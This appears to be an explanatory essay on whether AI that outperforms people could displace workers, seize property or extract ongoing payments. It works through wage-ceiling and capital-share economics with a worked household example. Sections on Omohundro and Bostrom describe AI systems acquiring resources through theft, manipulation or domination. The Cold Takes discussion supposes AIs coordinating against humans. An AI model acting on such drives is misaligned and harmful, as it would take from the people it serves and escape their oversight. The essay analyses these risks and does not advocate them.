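# Could More Capable AI Outcompete, Loot or Prey on Humans? The Durability of Human Economic Standing

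## What does it mean for humans to be outcompeted, looted or preyed upon?

Economic standing is a group's ability to secure goods, whether through wages, property or political claims such as pensions. Humans have so far been the most capable economic agents on Earth, but AI systems, or organisations in which AI systems make most of the decisions, may come to outperform them at nearly all economically useful tasks. People could then lose their standing through fair competition, through the seizure of what they own, or through a steady drain on what they have and make. Some writers expect law and self-interest to protect humans from all three, while others expect neither protection to last long.

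### How the threats would reach one household

Ruth and Daniel are an imaginary English couple. Ruth is 58, keeps the books for a building-supplies firm and brings home £2,600 a month. Daniel is 68 and draws a state pension of £1,000 a month. They have £90,000 in a share fund, which pays them about £300 a month, and they let out a garage for another £100. Altogether they live on £4,000 a month.

Ruth's pay is a wage, the price of her work. The fund holds capital, which in everyday speech means money but, as *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* stresses, also covers physical things that help to produce goods, such as factories and data centres. The £100 for the garage is rent, a payment for the use of something scarce that someone else owns. The couple have property rights in the fund and the garage, so they may use them, sell them and keep others from using them, and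 a court will enforce those rights. The pension, by contrast, depends on Parliament, which sets it and can change it, and the state pays it largely out of taxes on people who are now working.

Displacement means losing income or resources to better competitors who break no rules. Ruth would be affected first. An AI service offers to keep her firm's books for £50 a month, the firm accepts, and every other employer who might have hired her has received the same offer. Displacement can also work through prices. The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that competition among robot firms would raise the prices of matter, energy and space beyond what people could pay. The couple's savings would then stay intact but buy less each year. Daniel's pension could also be affected, because if enough people in Ruth's position stop earning, the tax revenue that funds it shrinks unless the state finds something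 else to tax.

Looting means taking most or all of a weaker party's property at once, by force, fraud or a change of law. An intruder could empty the fund overnight, or a skilful swindler could get Daniel to sign it away. A legislature that no longer cared about people like them could also legally tax savings and land so heavily that nothing was left. Economists call it expropriation when someone takes property without the owner's consent or fair payment, whether or not the taking is lawful.

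Predation means living off a weaker party by repeatedly taking some of what it has or makes. Suppose the couple cannot bank, insure the house or see a doctor without going through one AI-run company, and the company uses that position to take £400 a month from them. This would be ordinary trade if they got a service worth the money, but they get nothing they value in return. Over twenty years the company takes £96,000, which is more than a looter would have found in the fund.

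The three threats differ in what the stronger party needs from Ruth and Daniel. A competitor needs nothing from them and does not even need them gone. A looter needs them only until the transfer goes through. A predator needs them alive and earning next month, so it has some reason to keep them fed. This makes predation the mildest of the three in one respect, but possibly also the longest-lasting. Looting happens once and predation continues, while displacement may happen gradually or in a single dismissal. Rule-breaking is not a reliable way to tell the threats apart. Displacement by definition breaks no rule, but looting and predation may break none either if the stronger party writes the rules or hides the taking in a contract's small print.

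The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, distinguished looting from predation using the example of China in the 1920s, where warlords taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for putting down bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson explained that a "roving bandit" plunders and leaves, while a "stationary bandit" stays and takes a regular share, so he wants his subjects to keep producing. Olson therefore disliked the phrase "predatory state". He wrote that a settled ruler is less like a wolf among elk than like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison is apt, and it implies that the ruler protects his subjects for his own benefit.

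Other authors use "predation" for every kind of taking. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies it to Viking raids, feudal tribute and what governments extract. In Thompson's model, an AI may "steal" everything in reach, "skim" little enough that people do not flee to a rival, or "tax" at a rate that leaves them a reason to keep working. Stealing corresponds to looting, while skimming and taxing are predation in the narrower sense.

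### The argument in premises

The claim at issue is that humans in general could not keep their economic standing once AI had overtaken them, which goes well beyond the fact that any household can be swindled. The claim's premises are listed below, with the questions that test them.

1. AI comes to outperform humans at nearly all economically useful work. Measurements of what AI systems can do bear on this directly.
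2. Human wages then fall, perhaps below the subsistence wage, the lowest pay that covers what a worker needs to stay alive. Could people still earn a living if machines did everything better?
3. Humans therefore depend on property and political claims. Could people live on what they own? And would governments protect people they no longer depend on, or would there be what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop serving people as they stop needing them?
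4. Property and political claims hold only while stronger agents respect or enforce them. What happened when stronger groups met weaker owners? Would AIs respect human property to protect their own, as the economist Robin Hanson expects, since they would need shared law among themselves?
5. Stronger agents may gain by not respecting or enforcing them. When does a stronger agent gain more by taking than by trading, and do today's AI systems exploit weaker parties?

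The third premise describes a way of life that some people find quite attractive. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast, imagines a world in 2100 or so where AIs do basically all the work and humans live off the land or corporations they own. Economists call someone who lives on income from property rather than work a rentier. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, grants that humanity might become a rentier class, and that this may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view, but doubts that a competitive AI economy would produce it by default.

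Displacement from work requires only the first two premises. Looting and predation require the last two, and do not strictly require wages to fall, since someone with a good job can still be robbed. Falling wages make a difference to looting and predation by taking away the couple's fallback, and with it a form of leverage. Workers whom an economy needs can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has to keep them productive. The argument is weakest at the word "may" in the fifth premise. A stronger agent might gain by taking, but that does not show that it would gain, let alone that it would act on the chance. Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about this premise and the fourth.

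### Why a capable agent would seek resources

The fifth premise matters only if AI systems would have a use for what humans own. The standard argument that they would comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

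Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. More computing power would help it play better, and so would money, because it could buy chess books and tutors. The goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking into other machines or robbing a bank to get them. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because space, time, energy and matter are useful for nearly everything. In a transcript of the conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added that such a system does not "a priori care about who you hurt" in getting these resources.

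In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its now-usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading, because an agent can pursue a convergent goal without feeling any drive to do so. For example, people in modern societies file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

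Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources after it seemed to have enough. Bostrom considers an agent whose only purpose is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less than the last, but the agent would have no reason to stop if it gave up nothing to get more resources and had nothing better to do. But Bostrom allows that agents competing with others of similar power may lose more than they gain by expanding, and that strategic considerations among such agents could qualify the thesis in ways no one fully understands.

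None of this requires hatred of humans. The company that outbids Ruth for electricity need not know that she exists. Wanting resources also doesn't necessarily mean wanting to steal them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder among the ways such systems would get resources from others, and modern economies run mostly on trade. The thesis explains why an agent would want resources, but the method it chooses depends on what its makers have built into it and on the drawbacks of each method. The paper's remedy addresses both by giving the systems cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement like those that restrain people.

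### Many agents or one

The argument about human economic standing does not depend on one AI system racing ahead of all the others and taking over, as often happens in stories about dangerous AI. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a short essay, instead assumes that many organisations share ideas, progress is gradual and growth is peaceful. It argues that even then, keeping biological humans alive becomes a less and less profitable use of resources compared with the alternatives, and property rights are overridden once the gain from doing so is large enough.

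The agents need not be far cleverer than people, either. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, offers a rough calculation. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first system able to do roughly what a human can do at a computer could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The post assumes that the AIs coordinate against humans, so it is evidence only about their capacity. But capacity is enough for displacement, since several hundred million extra bookkeepers would be bad for Ruth even if they were all honest.

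Whether there are many AI agents or one matters more for looting and predation. Rival AIs might restrain one another, or defend human owners because the AIs want protection from the same courts. A single dominant system would face no such check. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that whether there would be one AI or many is a hard question, but that humans would be in trouble either way.

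### Where things stand in December 2026

The first premise is not yet true, but it is much closer than it was. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long a human would need to do the tasks they can complete. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend held, it would grow tenfold in a year.

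AI has progressed fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and more slowly in work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ordinary office work seems to lie in between. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it expects of human work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). A firm could hardly hand over a whole job to a model with that score,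 but it might well employ one bookkeeper instead of three.

AI systems have become much more capable, but humans and their institutions still own nearly everything, and the law doesn't let AI systems own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing this in the *Virginia Law Review*, arguing that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as corporations can. For now, if an AI agent takes over Ruth's bookkeeping, the £50 goes to the company that runs the agent, not to the agent. If the couple's fund holds shares in that company, a very small part of the money comes back to them.

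## Could people still earn a living if machines did everything better?

Ruth cannot charge her firm more than £50 a month for bookkeeping once an AI service will do the same work for that price. If the work takes her 150 hours a month, she would earn about 33p an hour. She could look for other work, and many economists would have reason to think she would find some, because even a person who is worse than a machine at everything has something worth selling. The English economist David Ricardo made this well-known argument in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one makes everything with less labour.

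### What comparative advantage proves

Suppose there are only two jobs, keeping accounts and cooking. In an hour, a machine can prepare 60 sets of accounts or cook 12 meals, while Ruth can prepare one set of accounts or cook two meals. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the five minutes it takes to cook a meal, it could have prepared five sets of accounts. In the half hour Ruth takes to cook a meal, she could have prepared only half a set. Ruth therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, meaning that she gives up less accounting for each meal than the machine does.

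Now suppose Ruth and the machine's owner trade one meal for two sets of accounts. Ruth cooks two meals in an hour and trades them for four sets of accounts, when she could have prepared only one set herself in that time. The owner gives up four minutes of machine time and gets two meals that the machine would have taken ten minutes to cook. Both gain, as they would at any price between half a set and five sets per meal. That range would be the same if the machine were a thousand times faster at both jobs.

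People who worry about advanced AI sometimes say that humans would be to it as ants are to humans. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin describe the hopeful reply. Even an AI that far ahead might trade with people because it would have opportunity costs, since it could not spend the same time on two jobs.

### The wage ceiling

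Ricardo's argument shows that Ruth gains from trading, but not how much she earns. The machine's owner will pay no more for an hour of her cooking than the price of the ten minutes of machine time it saves. If machine time costs £60 an hour, she can earn up to £10 an hour, and if it costs 60p, she can earn up to 10p. The same limit applies to any job an AI can do. If an AI does for £1 what takes a person ten hours, nobody will pay that person more than 10p an hour.

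A wage of 10p an hour would be bearable if the price of everything Ruth buys fell as far as the price of machine time, but a meal also needs ingredients, and those need land and energy. If the ingredients cost £1 whatever the price of machine time, then at £60 an hour for the machine, a cooked meal costs £6, which Ruth earns in 36 minutes. When machine time falls to 60p an hour, the meal costs £1.05, which takes her ten and a half hours to earn. Three meals a day would take her more than 31 hours, even though she and the machine's owner would still both gain from every hour she cooked.

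Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected to the appeal to Ricardo in a 2024 essay on whether superintelligent AI would spare the Earth any sunlight. He pointed out that trade can leave both sides better off than no trade and still not pay the weaker side enough to live on. He also objected that the argument takes trade for granted, when a much stronger party might prefer to take the weaker party's land or replace that party with a better trading partner.

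Whether machine time costs £60 or 60p an hour depends largely on how many machines there are. While they are scarce, using one to cook takes it away from more valuable work, such as designing drugs, so it is worth paying people to cook instead. Benzell and Fradkin have this situation in mind. But if chips and power cost only 50p an hour, a £60 rent gives other firms a reason to build machines and run more copies of the software, until competition brings the rent down close to 50p. Korinek (2021), in slides for a talk on AI and work, concludes that the cost of using AI machines would then determine wages, possibly at less than a human needs to subsist.

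Copying an AI system's software costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run on, and chips take time to make. A chip shortage could keep human pay up for years, and a law limiting how many AI systems firms may run could do so for longer. Without some such limit, the opportunity cost of using AI systems for work people could do shrinks as the systems multiply, which leaves firms with less reason to hire people.

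### Horses

The economic historian Gregory Clark gives horses as an example of workers whose wage ceiling fell below the cost of their feed. In 1901 Britain had 3.25 million working horses, which ploughed fields, hauled wagons over short distances and carried soldiers into battle. By 1924, after the spread of the internal combustion engine, there were fewer than two million. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it would not have covered the horse's feed, let alone the cost of raising a foal to replace it.

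Ricardo's argument applied to horses as much as it does to Ruth, but it did little to protect them when tractors arrived. Unlike the horses, Ruth has a share fund to draw on if her work stops paying, and she can vote for a tax on the machines that replace her. She can also retrain, and some customers may prefer a human to a machine.

The analogy with horses still holds up fairly well as a claim about work, since savings and votes are not wages. Employers don't keep paying for workers' upkeep just because they were once indispensable. The analogy is much weaker as a prediction that people would share the horses' fate, because that also depends on what people own and what governments do for them.

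### Moravec's forecast

Moravec (1993), the roboticist who expected robot firms to outbid people for resources, started from a different problem in *The Age of Robots*. He imagined robots running farming and manufacturing while almost all humans worked to amuse other humans. He argued that a service economy functions today because many of its customers earn their money in industries that produce essential goods, and spend some of it on services. Once robots replace those workers, money collects in the industries and stops flowing back. In what the essay calls the ridiculous extreme, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

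Moravec did not expect the extreme case to happen. He thought shareholders would still collect dividends and could pay for services, and everyone else could vote to tax the robot firms. He calls the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain" and says voters' main job in the next century will be to protect their retirement benefits.

The forecast about resources comes from a later book by Moravec, which Joy (2000) quoted at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had begun to fear the technologies he had helped to build, and called the passage "a textbook dystopia". It begins with South America's marsupials, almost all of which were displaced within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in placental mammals from North America with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems. Moravec argued that in a completely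 free market, superior robots would displace people in the same way, by outbidding them for resources. He added that people probably have some breathing room, because governments collect taxes and could use them to support people in style, "perhaps for a long while".

Moravec's dates have not held up well. In the 1993 essay, Moravec predicted that general-purpose robots would arrive between 2000 and 2010, first in factories, warehouses and offices and later in some homes. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, Moravec said that by 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots. That date no longer looks absurd, at least for office work.

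But the argument doesn't depend on the dates. The essay predicts that the price of essential goods will plummet, and the book predicts that people will be unable to afford the necessities of life. Both could happen, because goods whose cost is mostly labour would get cheaper as robots did, while goods whose cost is mostly land and energy, like the ingredients of Ruth's dinner, would get more expensive as robot firms bid for those resources.

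### What the economic models assume

Economists have since worked out when this would happen. In the simplest model, output depends on capital and the total amount of labour, whether humans or machines supply it. Adding one more machine worker lowers the total pay of existing workers and raises the income of capital owners by the same amount, because labour becomes less scarce relative to capital. If firms can then build as much capital as they like, wages may recover. But if production also needs a resource that nobody can make more of, wages fall and the owners of that resource collect the gains. Korinek identifies land and energy as the main resources of this kind.

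*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to full automation by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks and people crowd into the rest. Wages rise at first because the whole economy becomes more productive. Later there are too many people for the remaining tasks, and wages fall unless capital has grown fast enough to keep human labour scarce relative to it. The paper calls this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulates four cases.

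| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly in line with output, which rises 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
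| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

In this model, a collapse means that a worker earns no more than a unit of capital that could do the same task. That income might or might not be enough to live on.

If some tasks always remain for humans, the effect on wages depends on the speed of automation. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose for saving, depreciation and other parameters, their formula implies that wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year, and grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 per cent. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but they show that automation can be quite fast without hurting workers, provided it never finishes and people keep investing.

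This changes when Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The shortage of the resource makes further investment less rewarding, so capital grows too slowly to keep up with automation. But if AI also automates research, technology improves so quickly that wages rise again after collapsing. Korinek and Suh think fixed resources would probably limit this growth eventually too, but they do not combine the two effects in one model.

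*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, assumes that AI can do all work with some finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. People then do the work that would take the most computing power to replace. Their wage is at most W = A × C, where C is the computing power needed to replace them and A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. This is the wage ceiling again, with computing power in place of pounds. W stays above zero because computing power always has some other use, but in the basic model W stops growing even as the economy expands. If AI also improves technology, wages in the model can rise too, though more slowly than output.

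Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage would not reserve any essential work for people. Suppose AI did half of the essential jobs and people did the other half. AI's half could expand every year with the supply of computing power, but the human half could not and would soon hold back the whole economy. It would then be worthwhile to use AI in both halves. Some work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality, might stay entirely human, but its wages would be lower than the cost of automating it.

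Even so, Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. In the proof, some of them move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. Since they could always do this, in an efficient market they must earn at least as much by staying. The proof works only if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If people also need land and energy, workers in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for them. Ruth, who earns 10p an hour, can still cook two meals an hour, but she can't afford the ingredients.

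Restrepo thinks this exception is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that people own these resources as well as their labour. The second point is reassuring mainly for people who own some land or energy. Restrepo and Moravec seem to disagree more about whether the supply of resources would keep up with the machines' demand than about wages.

In two models from 2026, the answer depends on how easily AI can substitute for people. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats AI as artificial labour, which does a person's work but can be owned and accumulated by investors like machinery. More of it lowers total labour income if it is a close enough substitute for human work, and raises it otherwise. Near full automation, most jobs may disappear while the remaining ones pay as well as before or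 better. In the model, workers' savings help to finance automation in its early stages. Past a point that Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, income from machines and AI can finance the rest, so the economy no longer needs people like Ruth even as savers.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI can raise wages while lowering the labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, because output grows faster than pay. Wages fall only if AI substitutes for labour more strongly than it does under the model's chosen values.

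### Work that stays human

Several of these models allow for bottlenecks, which are essential tasks that limit everything else because AI cannot yet do them. Checking AI's work may be one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) allows for a "verification cost disease", in which pay rises for people who can verify AI's work because they are scarce. Epoch AI's trial of its own staff's tasks suggests that people still have plenty to check and correct.

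But a bottleneck task protects workers only until AI can do it too. Restrepo shows that if progress comes in jumps from better algorithms, the people who can do the last unautomated tasks may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when AI can do those tasks too. In a version of their model where workers differ in skill, Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking group at the top could earn more and more while most people's pay collapsed.

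Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also expects people to have work, but his reason is that customers will want a human to do it. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that listeners like podcasts by people, mistakes included, and that a flood of good AI art will make human art more desirable. He also cites the shift out of agriculture, which employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 per cent 200 years later. Food became cheap, and most people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 had imagined.

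The history is less reassuring than the point about taste. Former farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, so their experience is no guide to a world where machines can do every job. But a customer who wants a human singer won't be satisfied by a machine that sings better. Workers also wouldn't need a large share of income if the economy were much larger. Suppose they get 60 per cent of all income today. If the economy grew a hundredfold and only 3 per cent of income went to workers, they would together earn five times as much as they do now.

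Restrepo doubts that the taste is so firm, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when an AI equal to the best in the world was available at any hour and knew them perfectly. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society may keep for humans after machines can do them. With enough such jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. But they note that human judges might become hard to defend once AI judges were demonstrably fairer. A government could also reserve work for people by law. In one of their simulations this keeps wages rising, but the country loses a little output at first and eventually almost all of the output it could have had.

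Someone would also have to pay the singer, a problem Moravec raised in 1993. If hardly anyone earned money in the rest of the economy, the audience would have to live on income from property or payments from the state. People could still earn money from one another, but only out of income that someone had first received from those sources. Demand for human work could spread that income widely, which would matter a great deal to Ruth, but could not replace it. Rich owners of AI firms might spend heavily on human company and art, but AI systems that controlled their own resources might not.

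### Would workers' share of income fall to zero?

The Stratechery article was a reply to an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expect AI to make capital a true substitute for labour and labour's share of income to go to zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that this would require one of two extreme conditions: machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people across the whole economy, or capital would have to keep growing faster than the workforce forever.

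The second condition is that each additional machine must earn more than the return savers demand plus the value the machine loses each year. Rapid progress makes this harder to meet because it makes last year's chips obsolete. In Albrecht's example, savers want 3 per cent a year and AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, so a new machine has to earn more than 33 per cent of its price each year, however many machines already exist. If returns drop below that, capital stops growing. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could rise from 30 to 40 per cent today to perhaps 70 or 80 per cent and then stay there.

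Albrecht's first condition looks less extreme next to Restrepo's model, which arrives at perfect substitution by assuming only that AI can do every job and that computing power keeps growing. The argument about obsolescence is better because it challenges the second assumption, but it is not decisive. A chip that loses value when a better one comes out still computes as fast as before, so the world's computing power can rise even while owners write off a third of their investment each year. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second. All human brains together might manage about 10^28. If computers got anywhere near 10^54, labour's share of income would be close to zero.

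Even if Albrecht's conclusion is right, workers would receive a much smaller share of total income. That would not necessarily make them poorer, as the calculation about human singers shows. A smaller share would affect their power more than their ability to buy food, because it would weaken their leverage over employers and the state.

### What wages have done so far

The historical evidence supports the view that automation will raise pay, at least for now. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises wages. Autor and Kausik estimate that the share is above that level in the United States and in all eleven other industrialised countries they studied.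 They attribute 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share.

Those wage data end before chatbots and AI agents came into use, when machines could do only some of what people do. They are also averages, which can hide losses to individuals, such as a 58-year-old bookkeeper who has to start again in another trade. More importantly, both sides expect wages to rise at this stage. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, pay grows for several years before it collapses, so a country on that path would have healthy wage figures until quite late.

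## Could people live on what they own?

If Ruth's pay fell to pennies an hour, she and Daniel would have to live on his pension and whatever their property brings in. Their share fund and garage pay £400 a month, a tenth of what they spend. The fund now pays 4 per cent a year, so they would need another £780,000 in it to replace her wage.

But the fund might pay much more if machines did all the work. Money that firms now pay workers would go to the owners of machines and AI systems, including people with share funds. If the fund paid 39 per cent a year, the couple would have their £4,000 a month without Ruth working at all. Humans could live as rentiers, much as retirees live on their savings. But even if nobody steals and the courts go on enforcing property rights, this works only for people who own enough to begin with, and only while what they own can pay for what they need.

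### When capital earns nearly all the income

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5 per cent. They call an economy fully automated if capital is abundant and machines could supply every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but the economy would not depend on their work.

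Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn more on their savings. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich built up more capital, each piece of it earned less and each worker became more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically ranged between 20 and 40 per cent. But robots that need no workers, they argue, would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100 per cent.

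Albrecht objects that capital's share would stop at perhaps 70 or 80 per cent. That would not change much for the couple, but if investors kept building machines until returns fell to 3 per cent, as in Albrecht's example, the fund would pay slightly less than it does today.

If nearly all income came from capital, income would be about as unequal as wealth. Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses, income inequality would settle at a high level, such as 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63,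 for South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would keep growing if some families saved more or earned higher returns than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, one growing by 10 per cent a year and the other by 8 per cent. After a century the first family is six times as rich as the second, and after two centuries 39 times. Today the second family's children could catch up by saving from good wages. Without wages, a family that spent its capital could hardly ever get it back. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the heirs of people who were rich at the start, saved the most, and took enough risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bankrupt.

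They also expect large investors to keep earning more than small ones, partly because many fast-growing firms stay private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now, and someone with Ruth's savings usually can't buy into them.

All of this requires property to last for generations. Trammell and Patel imagine a more stable world than today's, where wars and other shocks no longer break up fortunes and owners can control what happens to their wealth after they die. They also treat AI systems as property. In their future, "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". They therefore worry about inequality among humans, which they would limit with a global tax on capital.

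### How much people own now

Many people would enter such an economy with almost no wealth to live on. About 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 per cent hold 54 per cent of the public shares that American households own, while the poorer half hold 1 per cent.

About half of what the poorer half own is property, typically their own homes. A home saves its owner rent, but Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is worse suited to profiting from automation than almost any other asset. It does not help produce computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not want it.

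English history gives little reason to expect ownership to spread by itself. Cummins's *Where Is the Middle Class?* uses records of every English death and probate (the legal process that values a dead person's estate) from 1892 to 1992. The share of people who left any significant wealth rose from 10 per cent in the 1890s to 40 per cent by 1950 and then stopped rising. The median person died with almost nothing throughout the period. Most of these people had wages to save from, which their descendants may not have.

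### Why owners might lose their lead

Trammell and Patel ask which humans would end up with the capital. In a 2024 essay, Beren Millidge doubts that humanity would become a rentier class by default, and expects human owners as a group to lose ground to AI even if they start with all the capital and everyone remains peaceful. Millidge compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still declined. Millidge gives five reasons.

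The form of capital changes over time. It used to be mostly farmland, but industrialisation moved the best returns to factories, mines and railways, and people who had started small in those businesses overtook the landowners. The next valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or something that nobody can buy yet.

Millidge's second reason is that it is hard for an owner to hold a little of everything. Index funds do this with large listed companies, but fast growth comes mostly from new firms, and the most profitable of these may not need outside money. Early industrialists, for example, often borrowed enough for one factory and paid for the next from its profits. The rise of private firms in America supports the point, although an ordinary fund gets some of the gain because listed companies own parts of some private ones.

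Some of the value also goes to the people owners do business with. A landlord or lender captures the whole gain from a deal only by charging each customer the most that customer would pay. Feudal landlords came close, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. They could not do this with industrialists, who knew much better than they did what a factory on the land would earn. Likewise, an AI agent that rented computing power for £100 and made £150 with it would have £50 to invest, if the law let it keep the money.

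This leads to dilution, Millidge's fourth reason. The newcomers reinvest their gains, so the old owners' share shrinks even while the old owners grow richer. Faster growth brings the next round of newcomers sooner.

The last reason is that managers know more than owners. Shareholders already struggle to monitor human directors. AI managers would think faster, coordinate better with one another and work in industries that their human shareholders barely understood. People might still legally own a company long after they had stopped influencing its decisions.

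The first four reasons explain how some human owners lose ground to others, as when a factory owner overtook a duke. Humans as a group lose ground only if the newcomers are AI systems that keep what they earn, which the law does not yet allow, or companies with no human owners. Managers are a separate problem because they can take control without owning anything. But a shareholder without control may still get a dividend, which matters more than control for Ruth and Daniel.

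### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose humans own everything at first and lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of investment. After 100 rounds they will own 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of the economy. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a round, it will by then be 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times its original size. Human wealth will therefore be roughly 5,000 times what it was at the start, even though humans own a much smaller share of the economy.

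The human share depends heavily on whether newcomers take a portion of each round's gains or of everything humans own. If they took 1 per cent of each round's gains, the human share would still be 91 per cent after 100 rounds. Millidge thinks the real loss is much larger, since established owners today probably receive less than half of the value that the economy creates.

| What newcomers take each round | Human share after 100 rounds | Human wealth after 100 rounds |
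|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of humans' gains | 91 per cent | 12,600 times the original |
| 1 per cent of all human wealth | 37 per cent | 5,000 times the original |
| Half of humans' gains | 1 per cent | 130 times the original |

Even in the worst of these cases, people are 130 times richer than before. But the supply of some things, such as land, does not grow with the economy. If the price of land rises as fast as the economy, a plot that costs £90,000 now will cost £1.24 billion after 100 rounds. With a leak of 1 per cent of wealth, the couple's £90,000 fund will have grown to £454 million, enough to buy only 37 per cent of the plot. The same applies to energy if its price keeps pace with the economy.

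Land rents could keep up with the economy without taking a larger share of it. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at around 5 per cent, and think it may stay low for a long time. If it stayed at 5 per cent, an economy 13,800 times larger would generate 13,800 times as much rent, from hardly any more land. Energy is less of a worry while people and machines can still build more solar panels. Trammell and Patel presume that the resource share would eventually approach 100 per cent, once robot factories and solar panels had filled the world.

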